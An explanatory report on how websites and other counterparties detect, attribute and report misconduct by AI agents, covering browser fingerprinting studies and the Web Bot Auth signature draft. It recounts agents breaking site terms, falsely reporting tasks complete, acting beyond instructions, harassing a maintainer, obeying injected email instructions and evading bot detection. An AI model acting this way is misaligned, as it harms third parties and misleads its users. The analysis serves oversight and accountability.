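# Site operators, platforms and counterparties as reporters of AI agent misconduct

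## Why customers stay silent and who else can see the misconduct

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps on someone's behalf, such as by filling in web forms, sending messages or running code. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments, and gives phone calls and online purchases as examples. Because an agent acts on websites and people outside its conversation with the user, it can do what the user wants and still harm someone else. It may break a shop's terms of use, overload a small server or harass a person who stands in the way of its task. Whoever asked for the work ordinarily reviews what the agent does. The people it affects can provide a second check, since they may notice its conduct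 and complain to a company that can stop it.

The customer is the person or firm that the agent works for and that judges its output. The agent operator is the company that runs the agent as a service, and the developer is the company that trained its model. Sometimes one company is both. A site operator runs a website, platform or interface that the agent uses. A counterparty is anyone else the agent deals with or affects, such as a seller or an email recipient. A third-party report is a notice of misconduct from a site operator or counterparty. Usage varies, and some authors call the account holder who deploys an agent its "operator".

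In an invented case, a customer asks an assistant to buy ten seats for an office outing as cheaply as it can. A ticket site offers a discount to anyone who opens a trial account, and its terms allow one trial per person. The assistant opens ten trial accounts under ten email addresses, buys one seat through each, and reports that it has ten seats at 20 per cent below the list price. The customer never asked it to break the terms, and no attacker interfered. The site has given nine discounts it did not intend to give.

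Agents can go wrong without an attacker. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogue 487 publicly disclosed agent events, of which 92 are safety failures with no adversary. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a more extreme example than the ticket case. A user tells an agent to make lots of money and is shocked to return and find that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The ticket customer has much less reason to be shocked, because the seats are real and were cheap.

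### What the customer checks

A customer reviewing this purchase will look at the date, the number of seats and the price. The receipt doesn't show the accounts' history, and few people would think to ask for it.

What users count as a failure points the same way. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out accounts of failure. They define a failure as conduct that departs from the user's own expectations of how the agent should do the job. By that definition, the ticket assistant failed only if its customer expected it to respect the site's terms. Of the 6,623 instances they found, 29.0 per cent concerned agents that ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early, and 26.8 per cent concerned departures from instructions or plans. None of their 23 categories specifically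 covers harm to outsiders; the nearest, exposure of information, accounts for 2.5 per cent. Because people choose what to post, these shares are weak evidence of how often agents harm anyone and better evidence of what bothers users enough to write about it.

A more scrupulous customer would still have trouble noticing misconduct. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and across the 23 categories, the failures that participants rated as more serious tended to be the ones they thought harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). An agent can even falsely report that it did the job. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a handful of agents for two weeks, often with hostile intent, and in several cases an agent reported a task complete when the state of the system contradicted it. A customer who relies on the agent's own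 summary learns even less about how it did the task.

Customers may also stay silent because they gain from the misconduct. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked participants to report die rolls that only the participants could see, and paid them from one US cent for a reported one to six cents for a reported six. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Among those who delegated the reporting to a machine, about 75 per cent were honest if they had to write out which number it should report for each roll, and about 15 per cent if they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The researchers argue that a vague goal spares people the moral discomfort of asking for a lie.

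"As cheaply as you can" is a similarly vague goal. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the interface. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, which is how people address assistants today, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for any cheating by the participants' own classification, and participants did not ask for significantly more of it from machines than from human agents. The experiments also measured only what people request, and no participant had to decide afterwards whether to disclose anything. Still, it is a reasonable inference that someone who preferred not to spell out the cheating will not want to report it to the party who was cheated.

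Reporting also has drawbacks for the customer. The ticket customer would probably lose the seats. The customer may also face legal liability. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a principal who fails to supervise an agent that commits a tort (a civil wrong) can be liable for negligent supervision. A customer's report would put that failure in writing. The benefit of reporting, meanwhile, goes entirely to the site. The developer's training may not correct this imbalance, since *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that value alignment had until then centred on the model provider and the user and left out third parties.

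No published rate has come to light for how often customers report such conduct anyway. The nearest evidence is in the survey by Mittal and colleagues, who asked participants what they did, or would do, after a failure. The researchers sorted the longer-term remedies into changed permissions, changed instructions, manual verification and other minor measures. Among participants who had experienced the failure in question, changed instructions were the most common remedy, at 36 per cent. One participant discarded the agent's changes, redid the fix by hand and from then on inspected every change before accepting it. Telling the developer or the injured party is not a separate category. This is weak evidence that customers stay silent, because the survey asked how people recovered and how they would work differently, and those questions do not invite answers about complaints.

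Some users do go public. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) analysed more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which AI systems showed scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring direct instructions or lying to users. Nobody knows how many other users saw something similar and kept it to themselves, so the count cannot show what share go public. People are also probably most likely to post when the agent has wronged them, as when a coding agent deletes their files. Incident collections could in principle fill the gap by recording who reported each incident, but not all of them do. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 child-related AI incidents, does not code the reporting channel.

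### Who can see what

If customers are unlikely to report misconduct, reporting depends largely on whether anyone else can see it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, concludes that the person who delegates, the person harmed and the person who must repair the damage are often different people. The table sorts misconduct by who can observe it.

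| Who can see it | Example | Who has a reason to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer only | An agent deletes the customer's own files | The customer |
| Outside party only | A badly configured price-checking agent overloads another company's server | The company that runs the server |
| Both | An agent publishes an attack on a named person | The person attacked |
| Neither | An agent puts a fabricated figure into a private report | Nobody, until someone checks the figure |

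Customer review works best in the first row. The second row depends entirely on third-party reports, which also matter in the third when the customer benefits from the misconduct or doesn't care about it. One incident in Wang and colleagues' collection fits the third row. A volunteer who maintains an open-source software project rejected a code contribution because an AI had generated it. The agent behind the contribution then searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Anyone could read the post, including the agent's customer, but the volunteer's reputation was at stake.

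The ticket case could fit either the second row or the third, depending on where the ten confirmation emails go. If they go to addresses the assistant created for itself, only the site can see the pattern. If they go to the customer's inbox, the customer can see it too, but still only the site has a grievance.

People can also see the harm without seeing the misconduct. In another incident from the same collection, an agent testing what it could do with a booking system removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore their place when asked. The displaced member had no relationship with the agent or its user, and may have thought the removal was a clerical error.

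No reporting channel reaches the cases in the last row of the table, though which cases belong there depends on circumstances. The consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report costing A$440,000 to an Australian government department with fabricated academic references that an AI tool had produced. An academic outside the firm found them after the report was published. If the department had kept the report to itself, they might never have been found. Incident collections cannot measure this class because they contain only failures that somebody noticed. Wang and colleagues also warn that their counts describe the public record rather than how often failures occur.

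The academic in the Deloitte case was neither a customer nor a victim. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes similar outsiders, volunteer researchers who kept finding new sites where rogue agents had gathered. These people have no loss to recover, so their reports depend on curiosity and spare time.

### The chain a report must survive

An outside party that sees misconduct has only part of the evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that the company that deployed an agent may be unable to see its downstream effects. They suggest that reports from counterparties could help, especially for agents on private machines, where no intermediary can watch. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the affected party sees what the agent did but not the account behind it, while the company that hosts the model sees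 the account and the model calls but not what they led to outside. In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

A third-party report therefore has to get through six links before it changes anything. The table follows the ticket case through them, with numbers invented only to show how the arithmetic works. Each probability is the chance that an act passes one link, given that it has passed all the earlier ones.

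| Link | What it means in the ticket case | Invented probability | Acts left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible outside | The sign-ups leave traces in the site's records | 0.8 | 800 |
| Detected | The site connects the ten accounts and recognises abuse | 0.5 | 400 |
| Attributed | The site works out which company's agent it was | 0.3 | 120 |
| Reported | Somebody at the site writes a notice | 0.5 | 60 |
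| Received by someone able to act | The notice reaches staff who can find the session and restrain the agent | 0.6 | 36 |
| Acted on | Those staff correct the agent, warn the customer or close the account | 0.5 | 18 |

The chance that one act of misconduct ends in a remedy is the product of the six figures in the column, 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.018, or 18 acts in 1,000. The product is this low even though no single figure is below 0.3. If all six figures were 0.9, only 53 per cent of acts would end in a remedy.

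People can see an AI agent's activity without recognizing that it comes from an AI. A bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model answered questions on Reddit for about a week, and readers upvoted its comments as human contributions. Wang and colleagues note that an engineer identified the account, not the users who had been talking to it. Attribution can fail even after good detection. Chan and colleagues doubt that a counterparty who has dealt with an anonymous agent would have information that an investigator could use.

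Incentives matter again at the fourth link. The ticket site has a grievance, but nine lost discounts may be worth less than an hour of staff time, and closing the ten accounts is quicker than writing to a company that may not answer. At the last link, the agent operator has to restrain a service its customer is happy with. It may want to keep the goodwill of the sites its agent depends on, or it may worry about its reputation. Chan and colleagues mention reputation as a reason for companies to be wary of incident reports.

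Because the figures multiply, the result for a chain can't be higher than the figure for its weakest link. If five links are at 0.9 and attribution is at 0.05, the product is about 0.03, and raising the other five to 1 would increase it only to 0.05. In the table, perfect visibility would raise the result from 18 acts to 22 or 23, while perfect attribution would raise it to 60.

Multiplying the figures works only if each one is conditional on the links before it. Suppose 70 per cent of all agent visits to the ticket site carried a verifiable signature, but only 30 per cent of the visits it had caught abusing trials did. The chain should use 30 per cent, since 70 per cent would overstate the result. The two figures could differ because agents that identify themselves may also be better behaved. The order of the links matters less. A site can send its report first and leave attribution to the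 recipient, as long as the figures are conditional in that order.

The calculation covers a single act, but agents repeat the same acts across sites. If an assistant played the same trick on 100 sites, and each site had an independent 1.8 per cent chance of getting a remedy, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.982^100, or about 84 per cent. One effective report might then be enough to stop the practice everywhere. That estimate is probably too high, because the sites' chances are unlikely to be independent. An assistant that gives no verifiable identity to the first site will probably give none to the other 99, and if none of the 100 sites can attribute the trick for that reason, repetition does not increase the chance of a remedy.

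## What a site or counterparty can detect

When the assistant in the ticket case opens a trial account, the ticket site's server receives a series of requests. Each request carries some information about the machine and program that sent it, which the site operator can use to judge whether the visitor is a person or a program. To judge whether the visitor is doing anything wrong, the operator usually needs the site's account and order records.

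### What reaches the server

Every request comes from an IP address, which shows roughly where the connection originates and whether it belongs to a home, a university or a data centre. Before any page loads, the visiting program also sends a greeting that lists the encryption methods it supports. Programs differ in what they list, so the greeting works as a fingerprint of the software. The program also sends a User-Agent string, a line of text that gives its name and version, although its maker can set this text to anything. Once the page has loaded, a script on it can read traits of the browser and the machine, such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores, and can time the visitor's keystrokes, scrolling and mouse movements. If the visitor has logged in, the operator can also see which customer's account is in use.

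How much of this reveals an agent depends largely on where the agent runs. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents and several older automation tools to their own test sites and analysed 1,383 visits. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted to a forum on a test site. The table combines the two studies' findings.

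| Signal | Agent on the customer's own computer | Agent in a cloud browser |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The customer's | A data centre's, or a rented home connection |
| Encryption greeting | Often the same as an ordinary browser's | Often peculiar to the product |
| User-Agent string | The customer's browser version | An ordinary browser, sometimes an unusual version |
| Screen, fonts, processor cores | Mostly those of the customer's machine | Those of a virtual machine |
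| Login session | The customer's, if the agent works in the customer's browser | The customer's, if the customer hands over a password |
| Typing, scrolling, mouse | Unlike a person's | Unlike a person's |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, is easy to recognise. Both studies found that it reported 13 processor cores and a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, a combination no other tool in either study had. A site can tell an agent running on the customer's computer from the customer almost only by how it uses the page. With all seven agents that Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested, the pointer jumped straight to the place of the click instead of moving across the screen as it does when a person uses it. Manus, an agent from Meta, averaged 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

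Such signs are harder to use when the customer and the agent take turns. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore, describes sessions that pass from a person to an agent and back, for example when a shopper browses a store and leaves the checkout to an assistant. Lee and Elmore, who work for Cloudflare, a network company that sells bot detection, report that suspicious behaviour often begins in the middle of a session. A check at login would miss an agent that takes over later. Cloudflare therefore uses a script that monitors behaviour throughout the visit.

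### Silent agents

Brent Maynard, of the network company Akamai, calls an agent "silent" if it acts through an ordinary browser or customer session and gives no verifiable identity. The term covers honest assistants as well as malicious programs. Akamai sells bot management, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but public documents and other reporting support much of what he describes.

Meta launched its assistant Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse connects to a service through the service's public programming interface if there is one, and otherwise uses the website through a browser in Meta's cloud, according to The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access*. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that Meta told users this browsing "will appear as your activity", and that Meta's documentation lists five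 crawlers but not Muse. Site operators use a robots.txt file to state which programs may fetch which pages, and its rules identify programs by their User-Agent names. In September, Amazon's file disallowed 99 named agents from the entire site, but Amazon had no name to enter for Muse.

SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and so put an undisclosed third party inside customers' accounts. Yet Amazon recognised Muse well enough to show Muse users a notice about an unauthorised AI agent. A site can therefore sometimes detect an agent that does not identify itself, and Muse's cloud browser may have left traces like those that revealed ChatGPT Agent.

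Instinct, another consumer assistant, keeps a permanent desktop in the cloud and works with the customer's stored credentials, including those for email and payment. OpenAI's dots, by contrast, identify themselves to sites some of the time. Each dot has its own virtual computer in the cloud and can use the customer's machine only with explicit permission, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots*. Maynard says that a dot signs its requests when it browses from the cloud but not when it works from the customer's computer. OpenAI advises customers whose dot is blocked in the cloud to have it try the connected computer. A site operator that blocks a signed dot may therefore receive the same agent again, unsigned and from a home internet address, and be less able to say whose agent it was if something goes wrong.

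Other products also mix labelled and unlabelled traffic. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria switched on Cloudflare's free controls, the controls blocked some requests that came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers and carried the names of their bots. But the companies' browsing agents, Claude for Chrome and Comet, finished their tasks from the researchers' own computers without interruption.

### How many agents identify themselves

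The lowest published figure for how often agents identify themselves comes from Arkose Labs, which sells tools for detecting and controlling agents. Personal AI agents do so less than 3 per cent of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions*. The article announces a product for businesses that cannot rely on agents to identify themselves, and it does not give the sample or method behind the figure.

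A rate like this depends on how well the seller can count agents that do not identify themselves. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 agents identify themselves, a true rate of 3 per cent, and the seller's detector finds half of the other 970. The seller would then report 30 in 515, or about 6 per cent. If the detector also mistook 1,000 people for agents, the reported rate would fall to about 2 per cent. Errors can therefore push the figure in either direction, and nobody outside the company can correct for them without the detector's error rates.

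Academic studies count products instead. Of the seven agents in the *FP-Agent* study, at least four (Atlas Agent, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern) did not take part in Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing web requests with a cryptographic key. Fayolle and colleagues report signature headers from only one of their six agents, ChatGPT Agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used products and includes a category for how each interacts with the ecosystem around it. But a survey of products can show only whether an agent has a way to identify itself. Even if half of all products signed their requests, one popular product that didn't could account for most visits. These counts make a low rate plausible but don't confirm Arkose's number.

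### How often detection is right

If most agents do not announce themselves, site operators have to infer their presence. Classifiers do this very well in laboratory tests. Fayolle and colleagues trained a program to identify which tool made a visit, or whether a human did. It was right 60 per cent of the time from network addresses alone, 45 per cent from encryption handshakes alone, 93 per cent from browser traits alone and 99 per cent from all three together. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added request timing and behaviour on the page, and reported 100 per cent accuracy across six agents, human users and older crawlers. The classifier in the *FP-Agent* study also made no errors when it combined browser traits with behaviour.

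The studies disagree about how useful browser traits are on their own. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria found them much weaker, because three of their agents had identical fingerprints when run on the same Mac. Fayolle and colleagues examined different agents and included request headers and permission settings in their browser data, which may account for some of the difference.

These results are less reassuring about false positives, or people mistaken for agents. The human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' data came from two of the researchers' own laptops, so their classifier may partly have learned to recognise those machines. *FP-Agent* has a better baseline of 546 human sessions, about a fifth of which (109) would have been in the test set. Even if a detector misclassified none of those 109 sessions, its true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence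 level. The uncertainty is larger in practice because the sessions came from undergraduates at one university, each of whom supplied several.

Even a 3 per cent false alarm rate would be a serious problem for a busy site. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 of them by agents. A detector that caught every agent and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of people would raise 3,970 alarms, and 2,970 of those, or about three in four, would be for people. If the shop reported every alarm, most of its reports would accuse an agent operator over a person's session. Its reports would be much more accurate if it reported only sessions that also showed clear misconduct, but it would then depend on its own records at least as much as on the detector.

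Conditions outside the laboratory make detection harder in other ways. When Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested their classifier on a task that was not in its training data, its F1 score from behaviour alone fell from nearly 1 to between 0.63 and 0.80. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. With browser traits added, the score stayed above 0.93. The classifier can only choose among agents it was trained to recognise, so it cannot identify a new one. It also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best results. Kang and colleagues report a score above 0.6 after three requests, but that is far from certain. An agent could finish a short task before a site operator had much evidence.

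Ordinary sites have weaker protection than these classifiers. Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents in the *FP-Agent* study. That agent, Manus, is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so it was probably detected because it identified itself honestly. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, two agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model, the open-source OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence, including two kinds of CAPTCHA, the puzzles meant to tell people from machines. Deliberate disguise was often less successful. The stealth mode of one tool, Crawl4AI, reported a non-standard value for notification permissions, which made it easier to spot. Developers can correct such mistakes once researchers publish them.

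### From "an agent" to "an agent that misbehaved"

A site operator can often tell that its rules were broken without knowing who or what broke them. Ten trial accounts that belong to one buyer break the ticket site's terms whether a person or an assistant opened them. Lee and Elmore similarly recommend judging visitors by behaviour, because people commit fraud too and many bots are useful. The ticket site can close the accounts on this evidence alone. It needs to know that an agent was involved only if it wants to tell the company that runs the agent.

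An agent can break some rules just by being present. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) reports that most US banks require customers to log in to their accounts themselves. A bank that detects an assistant in an account has therefore found a violation, even if the assistant only reads the balance. The customer's consent does not change this, because a customer cannot waive the bank's terms. According to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, Charles Schwab's chief executive put the number of attempts by major agents that his firm blocks each week in the "tens and twenties", which excludes any attempts Schwab did not notice.

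It is much harder to establish that an agent went beyond its user's instructions. Axios reported in October 2026 that large US banks had seen agents that appeared to do this. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills said the agents were largely following their users' instructions without the bank's permission. But she also described apparently unauthorised actions, including an agent that phoned a bank with a complaint before consulting the account holder. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* describes a call that the agent made without being told to, treating it as a necessary step in its task.

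The evidence for this is thin. IBTimes UK says the claims about agents exceeding their instructions came from Axios, while Reuters reported only that banks were blocking agents. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* notes that the Axios report does not establish any financial losses. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thought most of the activity was customers sharing their passwords with assistants they had chosen.

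Better detection would not resolve the disagreement. In an example adapted from Tom's Hardware, a customer asks an assistant to buy something with a credit card that has reached its limit. The assistant logs in to the customer's bank and moves money from savings to cover the purchase. The bank's record shows a valid login and a transfer between two accounts with the same owner, and it would look the same if the customer had asked for the transfer. It could also look the same if a third party had planted the instruction, since one early tester of Instinct hid instructions in an email and watched the agent follow them. Maynard, whose company sells detection, concedes that banks cannot buy a solution to this problem, because nothing in the request shows what the customer wanted.

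The bank can ask the customer whether they told the agent to make a transfer. But a customer who regrets the transfer has a reason to say the agent made it unprompted, and one who gains from a broken rule has a reason to say nothing. The conversation between customer and agent would be better evidence, and the agent's operator is more likely than the bank to have it. Meta's Muse, for example, asks users to confirm sensitive actions such as purchases, so Meta may be able to check whether a user approved one. If the bank reports what happened in the account without assuming who intended it, the recipient can compare the report with those records.

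### Counterparties without server logs

The recipient of an agent's email has none of the signals in the table above, except perhaps a little timing information. They can see a name, an address, the text and the arrival time. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, agents had their own accounts with ProtonMail, an ordinary mail service, and answered routine messages without asking their owners. Such an address shows who provides the mail service, but not that an agent is writing or which company runs it. When an agent writes from its customer's own mailbox, the name and address belong to a real person. One early tester of Instinct found that it had sent an email on their behalf without approval, and the recipient would have had no technical reason to doubt who wrote it.

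The timing of replies only occasionally helps identify an agent. The software in Shapira and colleagues' experiment wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to look for work, so a patient correspondent might notice replies arriving on a half-hour cycle. But the scheduled wake-ups often failed, and people prompted most of what the agents did.

A maintainer who receives a code contribution has somewhat more evidence, including the contributor's public history and the code itself. The maintainer would have to ask the company that hosts the project for the connection records. Call-centre staff are in a similar position when an agent rings a bank, since they have only a voice and some account details.

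Site operators and counterparties are often better placed than a bank to recognise the misconduct itself. The volunteer whom an agent accused of discriminatory gatekeeping could tell without a log that the post was an attack on him. However, such people lack proof that an agent was responsible and have no way to tell whose it was. They can write back and ask, but a reply that names an owner is no better verified than the name on the first message, and Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority.

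## How signed requests work and what a valid signature proves

Anyone can type a company's name into an email or a User-Agent string. A website gets better evidence of who sent a request if the sender signs it with a cryptographic key. Web Bot Auth is the draft standard for these signatures. It comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the group's September 2026 version. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

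A public-key signature uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the owner's software uses the message and the private key to compute the signature, a string of characters. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check that the signature was made from that message with the matching private key. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A secret shared by the agent and the site, such as a password, would be weaker evidence because either side could have used it, and the agent operator could accuse the site of forging the request. Meunier and Major forbid shared secrets partly for this reason.

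### One signed request

Suppose the company that runs the ticket assistant owns the domain assistant.example, and the ticket site is at tickets.example. The company generates a key pair and puts the public key in a key directory, a file at a fixed location on its domain. It does not have to contact the ticket site first or register with anyone.

At 10:00 the assistant submits the form that opens the first trial account. Its software adds three headers, which are labelled lines at the top of a web request.

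| Header | Content in this request |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address of assistant.example, where the site can find the public key |
| Signature-Input | A list of the signed parts (here only the ticket site's name and the Signature-Agent address), the time of signing (10:00), the expiry time (11:00), an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth |
| Signature | The signature itself |

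To produce the signature, the software writes out the signed parts and the contents of Signature-Input in a fixed format and signs that text with the private key. When the request arrives, the ticket site, or a network company that handles its traffic, checks it in four steps.

1. It looks for stored keys that came from the Signature-Agent address. If it has none, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection.
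2. It picks the key that matches the identifier in Signature-Input. The identifier is a short string computed from the key itself, so the site can recompute it.
3. It checks that the signature has not expired.
4. It writes out the same text from the request it received and uses the public key to check the signature against it.

A request is verified if its signature passes the check, and invalid if the signature has expired or does not match. Meunier and Major recommend a third category, unverified, for requests the site cannot check, such as when the directory is offline. An outage at the agent operator is not evidence of misconduct.

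The ticket site stores the keys, so it does not need to fetch them again for the other nine sign-ups. The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day, but this slows the response to a stolen key. If the company learns at noon that someone has stolen its private key, it can remove the public key from the directory. But a site that fetched the directory at 11:59 may keep accepting the thief's signatures until 11:59 the next day, and the protocol gives the company no way to warn the site sooner. An agent operator that receives a complaint about a signed request therefore has to consider whether its own agent or a thief sent the request.

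### Why the identifier is an address

The ticket site should record the assistant by its Signature-Agent URL, the web address that led to the key, rather than by the key itself. Companies replace their keys from time to time, and each new key has a new identifier. If the site recorded only the key, the assistant would look like a new visitor after every replacement. The URL stays the same while the company publishes the new key beside the old one and later removes the old one, so any limit or block that a site has placed on the URL remains in force.

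The sender can write any URL in the header, so the URL is only a claim until the site has checked it. Meunier and Major forbid sites from applying any policy to a URL before finding a key there that verifies the signature.

The site must also record which key came from which URL. Suppose a ticket scalper publishes a key at scalper.example and sends the ticket site one signed request that correctly names that URL. The site fetches the key and stores it. The scalper then signs ten sign-ups with the same key but writes assistant.example in the Signature-Agent header. If the site looks up keys by their identifiers alone, it finds the stored key, the signatures verify, and its log attributes the sign-ups to assistant.example. Any report based on that log would name the wrong company. The assistant's operator can't notice or stop this, because the site never fetches its directory. If the site instead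 looks up the URL and key together, it finds no such key stored under assistant.example, fetches the real directory, doesn't find the key there either, and declines to attribute the requests.

Even a correct URL does not always lead to a company that runs agents. By default, it points to the fixed location for key directories, which internet standards reserve for the domain's owner. But the draft also lets an agent point to a key file elsewhere on a host. The encrypted connection then proves which host served the file, not who controls it. If the host lets thousands of people publish files, the URL may belong to one of them, and a complaint to the domain's owner would reach a company that only stores the file.

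### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the URL signed the listed parts of the request. Meunier and Major write that it establishes nothing about who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

Even when a signature is valid, the agent's operator may be unclear, because agents often run on other companies' infrastructure. Lee's *The age of agents* describes Cloudflare's list of "signed agents", where the signer may be the platform that hosts the agent's browser. Browserbase and Anchor Browser, two of the first four entries, provide browsers for agents that other people build and direct. If the ticket assistant ran on such a platform and only the platform signed, the URL would lead to the platform, and the ticket site would have to ask which client was using the browser at 10:00.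 The draft allows both the agent and the platform to sign, which would answer that question, but it does not require both signatures.

A valid signature also doesn't show good intentions or authorisation. The scalper's first request, signed honestly from scalper.example, was as valid as any from a reputable assistant. In the case of the bank customer whose assistant moved savings to cover a purchase, a signature would show the bank whose assistant made the transfer, but not whether the customer had asked for it.

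A signature would also do little to help the ticket site detect the abuse. All the assistant's customers share one Signature-Agent URL, so the site would see the same identifier whether ten sign-ups came from one customer or ten. This is partly deliberate, as Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people because sites could use such keys to track them. The site would still have to connect the ten accounts through its own records, and identifying the customer behind them would take other evidence.

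### Signed requests as evidence in a report

Suppose the ticket site does connect the accounts and sends its log to the assistant's operator. The operator can check the ten signatures against its own public key. If they pass, it can hardly deny that its key produced them. The operator can still dispute what the assistant did, because the signature in the example covers only the ticket site's name and the Signature-Agent address. Until 11:00, the same signature would be valid for any request to the ticket site, whether it fetched the home page or opened an account.

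Meunier and Major warn that anyone who sees such a request can send the signature again with different content, which is known as a replay. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so few outsiders can see the request, but the ticket site and any network company that handles its traffic can. The operator could therefore accept that its assistant visited at 10:00 but suggest that somebody attached the signature to a sign-up the assistant never made. The ticket site would have no cryptographic way to disprove this.

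An agent can prevent this argument by signing more of the request. The draft does not require any of the additions in the table.

| Addition to the signature | What the log cannot prove without it |
|---|---|
| Method, such as GET or POST | Whether the assistant read a page or submitted a form |
| Path | Which page it used |
| Query string, through the full address or individual parameters | Which options it chose, such as a discount code in the link |
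| Digest of the body, a short string computed from the content | What it entered in the form, including names and email addresses |
| Nonce, a value that the agent uses only once | Whether ten entries in the log were ten requests or one request and nine copies |

The body is the most serious omission for third-party reports. Meunier and Major leave signing it optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and a compulsory digest would force agents to hold each upload in memory before sending it. That is reasonable for crawlers, but when an agent opens an account, posts a comment or places an order, the details are usually in the body, and complaints are often about those details. In the ticket case, the body contains the ten email addresses. If the signature covered the method and path but not a digest of the body, the site could show that the assistant submitted the sign-up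 form but not what it typed.

A nonce helps only if the site records the nonces it has seen. Short expiry times take less work but only partly prevent reuse. The draft recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours, which would let someone reuse a bare signature for far longer than a one-minute lifetime would.

A site can ask an agent to sign more of a request than it did at first. The site may refuse the request and send back an Accept-Signature header that lists what the agent should sign. The ticket site could require agents to sign the method, path, digest and nonce at sign-up and checkout, but not on its event pages. If an agent didn't comply, the site could refuse to open the account.

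The site's own setup can also weaken the evidence. To save computing time, a site may check one signature at the start of a visit and then recognise the agent by a session token, such as a cookie. If the sign-up comes later in the visit, the token may be the only recorded link between it and the agent. A network company may also check signatures for the site and pass on only the result. The site's log would then show that a request was verified, but the agent operator could not recheck the signature. To be useful in a dispute, the log needs the three headers and every part of the request that the signature covers. The site should also save a dated copy of the key directory, because the key may have been removed by the time anyone reads the report.

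Many reports will not need proof this strong. A cooperative operator can search its own records for sessions on the ticket site at 10:00 and see what its assistant did. To ask for that search, the site mainly needs a company to write to and a time to quote, and even a bare signature provides both. A signature that covers more of the request matters when the operator doubts the site's account or has kept no records of its own.

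### New addresses and private opinions

Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon its URL and start again under another. They do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients whose operators want sites to recognise them. If the ticket site blocks scalper.example, the scalper can register a new domain, publish a new key and return unrecognised the same day.

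The scalper loses almost nothing by switching to a new URL, but a well-known assistant loses its place on every list of permitted agents that includes the old one. Its customers' purchases then fail until sites add the new URL. Blocks on a signed URL therefore work best against companies with a reputation to protect, which are also the ones most likely to answer a complaint.

The protocol also gives sites no way to share their assessments of an agent. The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots. The ticket site may have solid evidence of trial abuse under assistant.example, but 99 other ticket sites will not learn of it through Web Bot Auth. If sites exchanged reports outside the protocol, a shared URL would help them tell that they were discussing the same agent.

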